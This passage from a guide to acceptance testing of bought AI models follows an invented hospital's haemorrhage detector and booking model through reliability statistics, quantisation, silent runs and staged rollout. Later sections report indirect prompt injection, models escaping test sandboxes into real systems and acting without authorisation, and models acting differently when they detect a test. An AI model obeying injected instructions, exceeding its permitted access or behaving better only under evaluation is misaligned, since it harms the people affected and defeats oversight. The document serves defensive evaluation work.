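Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a day and testing one takes a tenth of a second, the same one-in-a-billion requirement needs only 1.3 years of testing. Pretrained models are often in this position. The haemorrhage detector, for example, receives about 55 scans a day and could probably process thousands of archived ones in that time. However, Butler and Finelli add that the tester must also check each answer, which often takes longer than running the program. The hospital is limited by its number of labelled haemorrhages, which faster computers don't increase.

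### How much a record without failures proves

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should expect after watching it run for a time t₀ without a failure. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, the probability that the program survives a further time t is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. With no other evidence, we would have to observe a billion hours without a failure before we could give the system a 50% chance of running another billion.

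Other evidence can help, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it usually helps less than people hope. Suppose a supplier's method has produced n successful products and no failures. For someone with no prior opinion about the method, the probability that the next product will succeed is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92%, which is encouraging but does not justify believing in a one-in-a-billion failure rate. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. This problem is at least as serious for models, since two versions with the same architecture may have been trained on very different data.

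The lowest failure rate that testing can support depends on the system, the available evidence and how much confidence the buyer needs. Engineers often cite the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say they never proposed one. They also point out that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment works and the program that judges the answers can be trusted. A developer of self-driving cars might simulate a billion pedestrian crossings, for example, but could trust the result only to the extent that the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones.

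### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Bayesian statistics can reduce the amount of testing needed. The assessor starts with a prior, which uses earlier evidence to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors have evidence detailed enough to set all of those probabilities. If they invent the missing ones, their choices may determine the result.

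In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then finds, among all the priors consistent with those beliefs, the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. For example, suppose the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 trials. An assessor believes with probability θ that the component fails at most once in 100,000 trials, and has no view on how the rest of the probability is distributed.

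The least favourable prior puts the probability θ at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the rest just above 1 in 10,000, where the component breaks the requirement but has the best chance of passing the test. After n trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the component meets the requirement is at least:

θ × 0.99999ⁿ ÷ [θ × 0.99999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.9999ⁿ]

To reach 95% confidence, the assessor needs about 8,300 failure-free trials if θ is 90%, 17,300 if it is 80%, and 32,700 if it is 50%. Strong earlier evidence therefore greatly reduces the testing needed, but weak evidence doesn't reduce it at all, since 32,700 is more than the 29,956 trials given by the zero-failure formula.

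The method can require a very large number of test cases. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered a claim that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 requests correctly. To support it, an assessor whose prior treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 requests without a failure. An assessor who commits only to the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rates needs 46,861 under the conservative method, about ten times as many.

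A failure during the test raises the totals to 9,229 and 52,320 requests. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, which found that after fixing a fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. In the simple example above, a single failure would make the claim impossible to support, however many successes followed. The least favourable prior would then be one in which a good component never fails, so the failure would rule out the component being good. An assessor can avoid this by stating a probability that the component is very reliable but imperfect. That is easy to justify for a trained model, since hardly anyone expects one to be perfect.

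These calculations assume that the trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops this assumption and finds that, when the earlier evidence is weak, a longer run of successes can eventually lower the assessor's confidence. One explanation is that the tests may be so similar that even a poor program would pass them all. However, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes conditions under which the conservative answer is close to the one that assumes independence. The difference between the two findings depends on what the assessor can justify believing before the test.

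For most bought models, that probably isn't much. The best evidence would be the same version's record at other hospitals with similar patients and scanners. A supplier's figures can be a poor guide to local results, as they were for the sepsis model. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that prior beliefs strongly influence claims of extremely high reliability, and that how best to derive those beliefs from mixed evidence is still an open question.

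Littlewood and Strigini suggest that when the evidence cannot show that a system meets its requirement, society can decline to use the system, use it with limited confidence, or openly accept a less demanding requirement. The hospital chose the third option by tolerating 100 missed haemorrhages a year, which it can do only because a radiologist reads every scan anyway.

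## Environmental tests: changed inputs, hardware and load

The local test used scans from the hospital's ordinary work, so its result applies to ordinary conditions. An environmental test deliberately changes the conditions and measures how much performance falls. For a model, those conditions include its inputs, the computers and software that run it, and people who try to make it misbehave.

The basic procedure is the same for all of them:

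1. Choose a factor from the description of the operating domain, and a range slightly wider than the domain allows.
2. Decide how large a fall in performance is acceptable.
3. Vary the factor in steps, using the same test cases each time and keeping everything else fixed.
4. Find the step at which the fall becomes too large.
5. Record the last acceptable step as a condition of use and, where possible, set up the system to warn staff about anything beyond it.

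### Changed inputs

A CT scanner produces a stack of images, each showing a slice of the head. Thick slices can blur a small bleed into the tissue around it. The invented hospital can imitate thicker slices by averaging neighbouring thin ones, so it can test several thicknesses on the same 300 haemorrhages. Suppose it will accept a fall of 3 percentage points:

| Slice thickness | Haemorrhages flagged | Sensitivity | Fall |
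|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm (as scanned) | 279 | 93.0% | – |
| 3 mm | 277 | 92.3% | 0.7 points |
| 5 mm | 272 | 90.7% | 2.3 points |
| 7 mm | 251 | 83.7% | 9.3 points |
| 10 mm | 213 | 71.0% | 22.0 points |

The hospital would record 5 mm as the limit, but the model missed 28 haemorrhages at that thickness, and the 300-case sampling plan allows only 21. If the hospital routinely made 5 mm scans, it should run the full acceptance test on them.

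Simulated conditions can differ from real ones. For example, noise that a program adds to an image may not look like the noise in a real low-dose scan, so the hospital should check its results against some real scans.

The same method works for other kinds of input. If a model reads patient records, the integrator can delete one field at a time and then several together. For the language model that extracts appointments from radiology reports, the factors might include the report's length, language and number of typing errors.

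The product should visibly refuse head scans from outside its operating domain, as it should the knee scan in the installation test. The hospital can send it scans of children, or of patients who recently had brain surgery, and count how many it processes without a warning. If it processes most of them, staff will have to keep such scans away from it.

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which became a common benchmark for the robustness of image classifiers. It applies 15 kinds of distortion to a standard set of photographs, each at five levels of severity. The average score is of little use to a hospital, because it includes results for distortions that imitate snow and fog. The distortions are also public, so a supplier could train its model on similar ones.

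### Combinations of conditions

Two changes that do little harm separately can do a lot together. Suppose the hospital considers three factors with two values each. If it could test all eight combinations, it would get these results:

| Slices | Patient | Dose | Sensitivity | In one-at-a-time plan | In pairwise plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | Still | Normal | 93% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 mm | Still | Normal | 91% | Yes | No |
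| 1 mm | Moved | Normal | 91% | Yes | No |
| 1 mm | Still | Low | 92% | Yes | No |
| 5 mm | Moved | Normal | 76% | No | Yes |
| 5 mm | Still | Low | 90% | No | Yes |
| 1 mm | Moved | Low | 90% | No | Yes |
| 5 mm | Moved | Low | 72% | No | No |

Changing one factor at a time takes four tests, and the model passes all of them. The pairwise plan also takes four tests, but it covers every pair of values at least once. One of its tests must therefore be a scan of a patient who moved, taken with 5 mm slices, and the model fails that test.

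Pairwise plans save more work as the number of factors grows. Four factors with three values each have 81 combinations, and nine tests cover every pair. Ten such factors have 59,049 combinations, and 15 tests still cover every pair. The plan can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values are combined. After any failure, the hospital has to run further tests to find which pair caused it. Each test also needs enough scans with haemorrhages to measure sensitivity, so the hospital may have to simulate most of the conditions on scans it already has.

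Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, found a case in which conditions combined. They compared five open-weight language models with quantised copies that stored each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. In one set of tasks, the models had to find a fact hidden in a text, or recognise that it was missing. The texts were up to 128,000 tokens long and covered 26 languages.

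Across all tasks, the 8-bit copies lost less than 1 point on average and the 4-bit copies lost between 1.8 and 6.9. The losses grew with the length of the text and also depended on the language. In long English texts, the 4-bit formats lowered scores by at most 4.6 points on average, but one of them, BNB-nf4, lowered scores by 14 points in other widely used languages. In the worst case, BNB-nf4 lowered the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B by 59 points, while a Qwen model of similar size gained 0.6.

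An integrator that tested a 4-bit copy on short English texts would probably notice little wrong with it. BNB-nf4 is also the default 4-bit format in common software libraries, so an integrator might use it without deliberately choosing it.

### Number formats

The number of bits in a quantised model is a poor guide to how much accuracy it has lost. *OWL* (2025), which tested how well models recognise passages from books, reports that an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 70B lost up to 25 points on some translated passages, while a 4-bit copy often matched the original. The integrator should therefore test the exact copy it will use.

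Average accuracy can miss much of the change that quantisation makes to a model's answers. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that quantisation never lowered accuracy by more than 3.1 points in any of its five models, so an ordinary accuracy check would have passed every copy. But a copy can get some questions wrong that the original got right, and others right that the original got wrong. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) explains that the change in accuracy is the difference between the shares of questions in these two groups, while the flip rate is their sum.

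Suppose the supplier offers the hospital a quantised version that runs on a cheaper processor. It misses 12 haemorrhages that the original flagged, and flags 12 that the original missed. Sensitivity is still 93%, but the result has changed for 24 of the 300 patients. A radiologist should look at the 12 new misses, because the new version may be missing large haemorrhages and catching small ones instead.

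If the two counts were 15 and 6, sensitivity would fall by 3 points. To judge whether that might be luck, the hospital can compare the split with 21 tosses of a fair coin, which come out at least as uneven as 15 to 6 about 8% of the time. The evidence that the new version is worse is therefore suggestive but not strong.

Some flips would happen without quantisation. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes how Blagojevich and Sunderland first count the flips caused by restarting the model or changing its serving software or batch size, then attribute only the additional flips to quantisation.

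Quantisation can also change behaviour that accuracy tests don't measure, such as which requests a chat model refuses. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested this on three small models. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 prompts designed to get around safety training, and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it wasn't better at recognising harm. In a different test, Qwen2.5-3B continued a harmful reply that had already begun 18.0% of the time, and its 4-bit copy did so 24.2% of the time. The third model showed no significant change.

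Kaya used 8-bit copies as a control. In the test with replies already begun, the verdict changed for between 3% and 10% of prompts, although the overall rates hardly moved. A few changed refusals are therefore weak evidence of harm, and the integrator should compare rates over many prompts. The study covers only three models, all much smaller than those most businesses would buy. But since results for two of them moved in opposite directions, an integrator can't assume quantisation makes a model safer or less safe.

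### Serving software

A language model usually runs inside an inference engine, a program that loads the weights and handles requests efficiently. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested whether the choice of engine changes a model's answers. They ran five open-weight models on five engines and a reference program, with the same weights, the same type of processor and no random choice of words.

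Switching engines often made little difference. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, one Qwen model's scores varied by only 0.09 points. But a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 78.5% on the reference program and 61.9% on the Ollama engine, and its answers differed on 27% of the problems. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safety training also varied, by 8.9 points, across engines.

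Pape and colleagues traced most of the largest gaps to settings a user would hardly notice. Ollama added an extra marker at the start of each prompt, even when an option meant to leave the prompt unchanged was turned on. Removing the marker raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.4 points. Ollama also penalised repeated words, which presumably hurts performance in mathematics, where the working often repeats the same numbers. Turning off that penalty raised the score by 11.7 points in a separate test.

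As these results show, the main limit of environmental testing is that it covers only the factors someone thought to vary. Few integrators would have listed an extra marker in the prompt as a factor. Pape and colleagues found it because they changed the whole engine, saw a large difference and looked for the cause. An integrator can similarly run the same cases through the supplier's recommended setup and its own complete system, and investigate every large difference. This can reveal a factor that nobody listed, but not a fault that both setups share.

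After the largest defaults are corrected, smaller differences remain because engines do arithmetic in different orders. Computers round after each step, so the order can affect the total. With three significant digits, for example, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Such errors are normally tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the output may then differ.

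The integrator should record the engine and its version, the number format, the processor and all settings, and treat them as part of what it accepted. If it uses a hosted service and doesn't know some of these, it should write the date beside the result.

### Batches, load and lost connections

Inference engines save time by processing several requests in a batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the same prompt can receive a different answer depending on which other requests share its batch, because the batch affects the order of the arithmetic. *Vosti* (2026) traced some cases of this to two popular engines, vLLM and SGLang, and notes that such differences need not be bugs.

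How much this matters is less clear. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs, even with random word choice turned off. Pape and colleagues saw only slight changes when they raised the batch size from one to four. The integrator can measure the effect on its own system by running its test cases alone and then with growing amounts of other traffic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) used batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on several types of processor, and those sizes would be reasonable steps for this test.

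Larger batches also make each user wait longer. In *Bench360* (2025), an engine on a modest graphics processor produced 133 tokens per second in total with a batch of 16 and 191 with a batch of 32, but the average speed for each request fell from 8.3 tokens per second to 6.0. An integrator that measures speed with one request at a time will overestimate the speed each user gets under load.

For the haemorrhage model, the important measure is the time from scan to flag. Suppose the product processes one scan at a time and takes 4 minutes on each, so it can handle 15 an hour. If 20 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 5 an hour. After three hours, 15 scans are waiting and the next patient's flag will be about an hour late, perhaps too late to change the reading order. The hospital averages about 55 scans a day, but a serious road accident could bring many patients at once. The hospital can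 replay archived scans at 5, 10, 15 and 20 an hour and record the highest rate at which flags still arrive in time.

The hospital should also disconnect the product from the network for a minute, then ten minutes, then an hour. After each interruption, the hospital should check that every scan has either a result or a visible error message, and that no result is attached to the wrong patient. It should test a slow connection separately, because software that handles a complete failure may still wait indefinitely for a reply that never arrives. For a hosted model, the hospital can increase the delay in steps to find how slow the connection can get before requests fail.

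### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model reads its instructions and its documents as one stream of text, so it may obey an instruction that someone has hidden in a document. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Suppose the hospital's appointment model also reads referral letters from outside, and one contains an instruction to cancel another patient's booking. If the model can change bookings itself, it might cancel that booking without telling anyone.

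*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition held to measure this risk. The researchers wrote 41 scenarios in which a model used tools, edited code or operated a computer, and 464 people tried to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply.

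The contestants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all, so an integrator shouldn't expect a more capable model to solve the problem.

Even 0.5% is a high success rate if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). The success rate also stayed roughly constant throughout the competition.

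The competition made attacks easier than usual in some ways, because contestants saw the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they had only one turn to succeed, so the competition didn't test attacks that build up over a conversation. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse.

To test its own system, the hospital can use the same procedure as before, with a few changes:

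- **Factor.** It lists every place where an outsider can put text that the model will read, such as letters, forms and email attachments, and every harmful action the model could take.
- **Steps.** It increases the attacker's effort, starting with published attacks, then adapting them to its own instructions, and finally paying skilled testers to try for a fixed number of hours.
- **Measurement.** It checks the booking system for unauthorised changes, and the model's reply for signs that would alert staff.
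- **Condition of use.** It removes the model's access to any action it could not defend, or requires a member of staff to approve it.

The statistics of the previous section don't apply to hostile inputs, because an attacker looks for an input that works rather than choosing at random. A list of old attacks also loses value quickly. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which newly adapted attacks defeated defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. They therefore plan to repeat the competition every quarter.

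The haemorrhage detector is less exposed to attack because it has no instructions to override. Its scans also come from the hospital's own machines, so an outsider would first have to alter them.

### The Pentagon's test harness

Testing so many conditions by hand is slow, and large buyers would like to automate it. On 11 March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies to propose an "evaluation harness", a system that connects to any AI model, runs a set of tests and reports the results. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), DIU called the project MYSTIC DEPOT and ran it with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

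The harness had to simulate failing networks and heavy operational stress, attack models automatically, and keep testing them as new versions appeared. It also had to work on computers with no outside connection. Experts would compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together to find out whether a model helps its users. A hospital could do the same on a small scale by timing how quickly radiologists reach urgent scans with and without the flags.

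DIU also wanted methods for writing new tests. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, the tests had to resist gaming, separate good models from poor ones and use open models as a baseline. Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, quotes a further requirement that the system give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". Companies had less than two weeks to respond, with a deadline of 24 March.

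DIU does not appear to have announced a winner since then. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST would grade models in selected areas using exclusive data, but this seems to be a separate project.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was adopting models faster. A January strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an August commentary by Kane and Chaudhry (2026). In May, the department raised the number of suppliers of such models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing the evaluation could defeat the purpose of the deadline, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and then stop using it.

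## Run-in tests on live inputs before the outputs count

Environmental tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to vary. In a run-in, the integrator connects the component to its real inputs for some weeks before anyone depends on the outputs, so the component is tested under whatever conditions occur. A run-in can't improve a model the way it improves a batch of hardware, but it can reveal early failures in the new system around the model.

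A run-in can expose several kinds of problem that earlier tests tend to miss:

- **Faulty data connections.** A live scan may reach the model in a different format from an archived one, or before its last images have arrived.
- **Unforeseen inputs.** Technicians abandon scans halfway, repeat them, or scan an unconscious patient whose name nobody knows yet.
- **Faults that build up.** Suppose the product fails to release 10 MB of memory after each scan. At 385 scans a week it loses nearly 4 GB a week, and a computer with 16 GB to spare will fail in the fifth week. Restarting the computer every Sunday would hide the fault.
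- **Staff responses.** Radiologists may ignore the flags, or trust them too much. This appears only once they can see the flags.

### A silent trial that found a file-format fault

The first stage is a silent run, which medical researchers also call a silent trial or shadow mode. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction that will need surgery. On past images held back from training, it scored 0.90 on the ranking measure used for the sepsis model, where guessing would score 0.5.

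From August to December 2020, doctors treated patients as usual. A separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit, hid the predictions from the doctors, and later recorded which patients had surgery. The trial covered 523 kidney examinations in 150 patients, and 136 of the examinations were of obstructed kidneys. The model's score fell to 0.50, and at its chosen threshold it flagged every kidney.

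The team had three possible explanations. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61), the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images looked different. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, which lose some detail when saved, while the new ones were PNGs, which don't. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the score rose to 0.84.

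Even after that change, the model still flagged about three-quarters of the unobstructed kidneys at the same threshold. The researchers retrained it on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial with 711 examinations. The retrained model scored 0.92 and flagged 99% of the obstructed kidneys and 48% of the unobstructed ones. The second trial was necessary because the researchers had found the fix by experimenting on data from the first.

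A hospital that bought this model and tested it only on archived JPEG files could easily have accepted it. The Toronto team had built the model themselves, so they could examine every step of the image processing. A buyer who couldn't inspect the processing would have seen that the model flagged everything, but would have had to ask the supplier why.

Silent runs can also reveal that the patient population has changed. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* reports a silent run on 375 chest X-ray exams in May and June 2020. The patient deteriorated within 96 hours after 10.1% of these exams, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test set, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

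### Setting up the hospital's silent run

The invented hospital can copy the setup of a study of a real haemorrhage detector, *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*. The researchers left the software's notifications and worklist reordering switched off, and sent the images it marked to a separate research archive. The radiologists and the software received the same images.

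During the silent run, nobody who reports scans should be able to see the model's flags, because their reports supply most of the labels for live scans. This run is the hospital's last chance to collect labels that the model has not influenced.

The hospital also needs a rule for scans where the model flags a haemorrhage but the radiologist's report mentions none. It could ask one radiologist to check these every day, after the first report is final, and to call the patient's doctor if the bleed is real. The run is then not completely silent, but the hospital could hardly justify recording a missed haemorrhage without acting on it.

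Some useful checks need no labels. With 93% sensitivity and 94% specificity, the model should flag about 40 of the 385 scans each week. If it flags 100, or 5, something has probably gone wrong with the data. The Toronto fault would have shown up this way within days, long before anyone knew which infants needed surgery. The hospital should also check that the number of scans leaving the scanners equals the number of results plus error messages.

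*Accelerating health system innovation*, which describes practice at Duke University's health system, adds measures of workload, such as the number of alerts per shift and the time needed to evaluate each one. During the silent run, the hospital can count the alerts but can only guess how long staff will spend on them.

### How long the silent run should last

The formula for zero-failure tests also shows how long the run should last. A fault that affects a share r of scans at random will appear at least once in n scans with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. At the hospital's 385 scans a week, that gives:

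| Fault affects | One week (385 scans) | Four weeks (1,540 scans) | Eight weeks (3,080 scans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 scan in 100 | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 scan in 1,000 | 32% | 79% | 95% |
| 1 scan in 10,000 | 4% | 14% | 27% |

A four-week run would therefore have about a one-in-five chance of missing a fault that affects 1 scan in 1,000. For a 95% chance that the fault occurs at least once, the hospital needs 2,995 scans, or almost eight weeks. It also has to notice the fault, which is easy if the product crashes and much harder if one result is attached to the wrong patient.

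Many faults occur only after particular events. If the product loses its connection whenever the image archive restarts, and the archive restarts once a month, a 28-day run may miss the fault. The hospital should list such events, including software updates and the night when the clocks change, and either extend the run to include them or trigger them deliberately.

Some hospitals run silent tests for longer. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently tested a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the test lasted six months, covered 1,052 admissions and produced separate results for each month. Monthly results can reveal a gradual decline in performance that a single total would hide.

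The silent run is a fairly weak test of sensitivity because eight weeks will bring only about 154 haemorrhages, compared with 300 in the archived test set. But the hospital can still use them to check that live performance has not collapsed. A model with exactly 90% sensitivity would miss 23 or more of the 154 only about 3% of the time, while one whose sensitivity had fallen to 80% would do so about 95% of the time. It would therefore be sensible to stop and investigate at 23 misses.

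### From a silent run to routine use

Because nobody acts on the outputs, a silent run cannot show what they do to people. Radiologists might read flagged scans sooner, or they might tire of about 22 false alarms a week. They might also read unflagged scans less carefully. To find out, the hospital has to let some of them use the flags, and it can limit the possible harm by starting with a few. Its plan might look like this:

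| Stage | Who uses the flags | Evidence for moving on | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run, eight weeks | Nobody | Every scan has a result or an error message; flags arrive in time; fewer than 23 missed haemorrhages | A result on the wrong patient; 23 misses |
| Limited use, six weeks | Four radiologists on weekday shifts | They read flagged haemorrhages sooner, and unflagged ones wait no longer than the agreed limit | A patient comes to harm because of the new reading order; radiologists stop opening flagged scans promptly |
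| Gradual widening | One more shift every two weeks, with nights last | The same results on each new shift | The same, plus flags that arrive late on busy nights |

During limited use, the hospital could turn the flags on in alternate weeks and compare those weeks with the others. This is fairer than comparing this year with last year, when the department may have had different staff. The first four users should not all be volunteers, because enthusiasts may respond to the flags more promptly than their colleagues will.

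Mahmood and colleagues suggest training users while the hospital evaluates the product on live cases, so they learn its limits before they depend on it. The hospital can keep the run silent by showing radiologists the model's results on scans they reported weeks earlier.

The hospital should write the stopping rule before the run begins, and name someone on every shift who can switch the flags off without calling a meeting. It should also practise switching them off, to check that the worklist returns to its normal order. If the supplier repairs a fault by changing the product, the new version should start again with a silent run.

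### Models that act through tools

A silent run is simple for a model that only produces a flag, but harder for one that acts. The hospital's appointment model, for example, might make bookings through tool calls. If it makes one booking per report, the hospital can record the booking it would have made and compare it with the one staff made. But if the model searches for free appointments, books one and then sends a letter, each step depends on the reply to the previous one, so the hospital must either let the model act or invent the replies.

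A reasonable compromise is to let the model read from the live system but send all its changes to a copy. Next, the model proposes real bookings and a member of staff approves each one. After that, the hospital can let the model make bookings that are easy to reverse, and leave cancellations to people until the model has a good record.

Long sessions deserve particular attention. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described a model built to work alone for very long periods. Tests before deployment had not revealed any serious obstacle to letting some staff use it under monitoring. During that limited use, the model took unauthorised actions, and OpenAI suspended access. Some of the individual steps had looked acceptable, and the problem was visible only in the whole sequence. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in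 long sessions.

OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious repeat over the next several weeks.

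OpenAI reported this itself and didn't say how many sessions took place before the first problem. The report is still good evidence for starting small, because OpenAI's tests missed the behaviour even though the company knows its model better than any buyer would.

An integrator should therefore run test sessions of the same length as those it plans for actual use, and count sessions rather than steps when deciding how much testing it needs. This soon becomes impractical as sessions get longer. If each session takes a day and five can run at once, the 2,995 sessions needed to catch a 1-in-1,000 fault would take about 600 days. For models used in such long sessions, a run-in can catch common faults, but the integrator has to rely on monitoring after acceptance to catch rarer ones.

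### Keeping tests away from real systems

A model that can act may do real damage during a test. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the model hub. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reported that models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

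In the tests, the models had to break into fictional companies. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the test environment. In all three incidents, the models at first mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. One model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, but another continued. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

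This happened in six runs, about one in 23,500. Someone reviewing a random thousand would have had a 96% chance of finding none. The tests were also unusual because they called for attacks and left out the public product's safeguards. A hospital's mistakes would probably be more ordinary. For example, a copy of the booking system that still holds real phone numbers might text patients about invented appointments.

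In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed practices that it now asks of outside testers. Most of them would suit any test of a model that acts:

- Block internet access by default, allow only the connection to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Make sure the task is possible. When a target is offline, models often look for another way to finish, which may take them outside the test.
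- State the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), which may be wrong.
- Monitor the run as it happens, with software that can end it and alert a person.

Correct configuration is not enough. The same post mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave a Claude model internet access. The model took unauthorised actions in that test too.

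### Models that can tell a test from real use

Some language models can detect that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Tests often contain clues, such as made-up data or an obstacle that looks designed to provoke a particular response. A model's behaviour can depend on these clues, as on any other part of its input, without anything like consciousness being involved.

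*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On the ranking measure used in the Toronto trial, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed commercial models, the newest model scored highest. The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores measure how well the models can tell tests from real use, not how often they do so unprompted.

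A more recent OpenAI study measured unprompted recognition of tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the study compared six models' written reasoning in a test of whether they respect warnings with their reasoning in similar real coding work. The reasoning included references to being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

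In OpenAI's study, all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, whereas the usual worry is that models will behave better when they recognise a test. This may be because they misjudged the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

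There is also some evidence that a model may behave better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave an Anthropic model a task with a tempting improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, the same statement made little difference (57% without it and 53% with it). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

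Integrators can't assume that smaller or older models are unable to recognize tests. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, asked 11 downloadable models to tell tests from real use. Most did little better than guessing, but the most accurate, at 77%, was one of the smallest.

All this weakens the inference from test to use. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the gap as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like real use. In their example, a model behaves deceptively in 5% of test runs, and the limit for real use is 10%. If test conditions lower the rate by 20 points, the rate in real use is:

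5% − (−20%) = 25%

The model passes the test but still exceeds the limit in use. Running more tests of the same kind would not help, just as it doesn't when test cases don't match the operational profile. But here the problem can arise even if the test tasks are identical to those in use.

A model that does something harmful in a test is capable of doing it, whether or not it recognised the test. A low rate of harm in tests is much weaker evidence about real use, unless the integrator knows how much the model's behaviour differs between the two and in which direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model's output so often included remarks that it was in a test.

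One remedy is to make tests more realistic. For its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI collected records of its staff's coding sessions with a model to compare with its tests. AISI warns that some tasks will always look suspicious because nobody yet gives models such high-stakes work.

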